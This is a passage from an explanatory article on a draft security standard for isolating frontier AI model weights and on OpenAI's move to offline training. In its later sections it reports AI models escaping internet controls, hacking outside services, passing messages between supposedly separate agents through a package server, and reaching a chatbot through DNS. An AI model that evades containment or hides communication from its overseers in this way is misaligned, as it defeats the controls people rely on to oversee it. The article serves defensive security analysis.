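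The cap does not protect small secrets. A 100-kilobyte description of a new training method could leave in less than a second. RAND has since found such insights far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge. The draft lists research and software among the assets to protect, but much of that work happens outside the enclaves, where the isolated network and the honesty of the staff protect it.

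### What it would do to training

Some developers train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which would take 185 days over the 1-megabit link. Moving it on a solid-state drive would take over an hour for writing and another hour for reading, plus travel time.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, in which several sites run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange updates on physical media once a day. If each training step took 30 seconds, the sites' models would diverge for 2,880 steps between exchanges, and a large model might learn much less well.

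A developer could avoid the problem by training each model at one site, if that site had enough power and chips. The draft also leaves open whether fast encrypted links between enclaves could ever be safe enough. If they could, the developer wouldn't need couriers, but a flaw in the encryption might expose the weights.

### What it would do to researchers

AI researchers constantly download libraries, datasets and other people's code. On the SL5 Network, all of this would have to go through a staging area for screening, with the delays that any isolated site faces. Even a one-day wait would be a serious nuisance to researchers who can now import what they need in a minute.

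The ban on interactive coding in the enclaves could do more harm by slowing research. A researcher studying a model's internal workings might try 20 small changes to a program in an afternoon. If testing and signing each version took a working day, the same work would take four weeks.

The draft proposes keeping as much work as possible outside the enclaves. Researchers can develop a method on lower-risk models, then submit a finished program to run on the protected one. This suits a lot of training research, but it works less well for safety researchers trying to understand why the most capable model behaves strangely, because a smaller model may not behave the same way.

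The access rules look even harder to follow. All access points to the SL5 Network must be in Red Zones, which only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft describes the highest clearance level as being for custodians of the weights. If the rules were applied literally, a laboratory with 500 researchers on the network would have to clear nearly all of them to that level or have a custodian escort them all day. A later version will probably need a separate kind of Red Zone for ordinary research.

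### Chips and people that don't yet meet the standard

In an ordinary AI server, the main processor controls the chips that run the model, called accelerators, and can read their memory. An intruder who takes over that processor may therefore be able to copy the model's weights. The draft requires accelerators that hold their own keys, decrypt the weights only on the chip, and block access from the main processor.

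NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because their memory isolation depends on a protected part of the main processor. Makers of commercial chips also don't design against physical attacks, but a state might well open up a chip.

An intruder might also misuse signed code by running approved programs that are harmless alone in a harmful order. For example, if one program copies a table of numbers and another sends results to a user, running them in the right order might send out the weights in pieces. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses this by having the accelerator check the order of operations. Developers could instead combine many small operations into larger programs and verify each one as a whole, which takes more work but doesn't require the chip maker's help.

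New security features take years to reach a chip, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to ask for them now. The draft also leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

People are at least as hard to secure. The draft's vetting includes a disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form, interviews with referees for the most sensitive jobs, and a new check every 13 months at the highest level. But a company can use only records that private employers may lawfully see, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff.

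Even requiring two people for sensitive operations may not stop an attacker with $1 billion to spend. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask whether Level 5 is possible without government help, such as classified contracts or new legal powers. They also ask whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings. An essay published by IFP, a US think tank, proposes a national effort to reach Level 5.

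These gaps are good reasons to doubt that a developer could honestly claim Level 5 soon, but weaker reasons to delay the measures that already work. A bandwidth cap still slows a thief even if the chips are imperfect, and requiring a second approver still stops an employee from acting alone.

### How OpenAI came to take its training offline

OpenAI began isolating its training more strictly after an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, when its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

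OpenAI used an internal package server to supply its research machines with outside code. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to this server to pass messages between agents that were meant to be separate, and also used it to reach the internet. An inward data diode would have made this much harder.

A second escape followed on 20 September. An agent doing a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the same route that Mikhalev found open in a supposedly air-gapped cluster. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

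A fast connection can transfer a lot of data in two and a half hours. A cap of 1 megabit per second would have limited any transfer in that time to about 1.1 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of a terabyte-sized model. There is no suggestion that this agent was trying to copy its weights, but the incident shows why a hard limit on bandwidth is useful even with quick detection.

In October, Campbell (2026) reported the policy change in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. That month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. The company tested these environments by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep programs apart), reach the internet by new paths and pass messages between isolated tasks.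 OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes these measures part of a wider policy. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind sandboxes and virtual machines, with network and cloud boundaries that cut off the whole computing cluster. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Halting output is useful against a runaway agent, but it probably wouldn't stop a person from copying the weights files.

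### How far this is from Level 5

The biggest difference between OpenAI's practice and an SL5 Network comes after training. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its staff use a new model for real work outside the isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and monitors everything the model does. An SL5 Network would have none of those outside connections.

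| | OpenAI's stated practice, November 2026 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet access | No external network connection |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Can reach the internet, Slack and source code | Stays on the isolated network |
| What keeps systems apart | Sandboxes, virtual machines, network and cloud boundaries | Separate networks in shielded buildings, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
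| Main danger addressed | A model that gets out or misbehaves | A state that steals or sabotages models |

OpenAI's training environment is closer to the Bonn hospital's server than to a strict air gap, because its isolation depends on software and network settings. Two escapes in three months gave the company good reason to test those settings, and it has tested them much harder than a hospital could. But the measures mainly protect against the model itself. A human attacker would look for the weights wherever they are easiest to reach, which might be a server that handles customers' requests or a researcher's computer. The speaker in *Security* mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on laptops, though this should become less common.

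Other developers have adopted parts of the Level 5 design without an air gap. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A company serving millions of customers needs a lot of outgoing bandwidth, so its limit can't be as strict as an enclave's. But it can separate the servers that answer customers from those that hold unreleased models, and set a much lower limit on the latter.

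A full air gap makes little sense for a model that customers use online, and the developer would do better to spend the money on caps, signed code and fewer people with access. The case for an air gap is much stronger for an unreleased model that does a large share of a company's research, because stealing it would give a rival years of work at once and its work requires less outside access. A developer that expects to build such a model should prepare a site and order suitable chips well in advance, since disconnecting the network could take only a day but putting up a shielded building would take more than six months.
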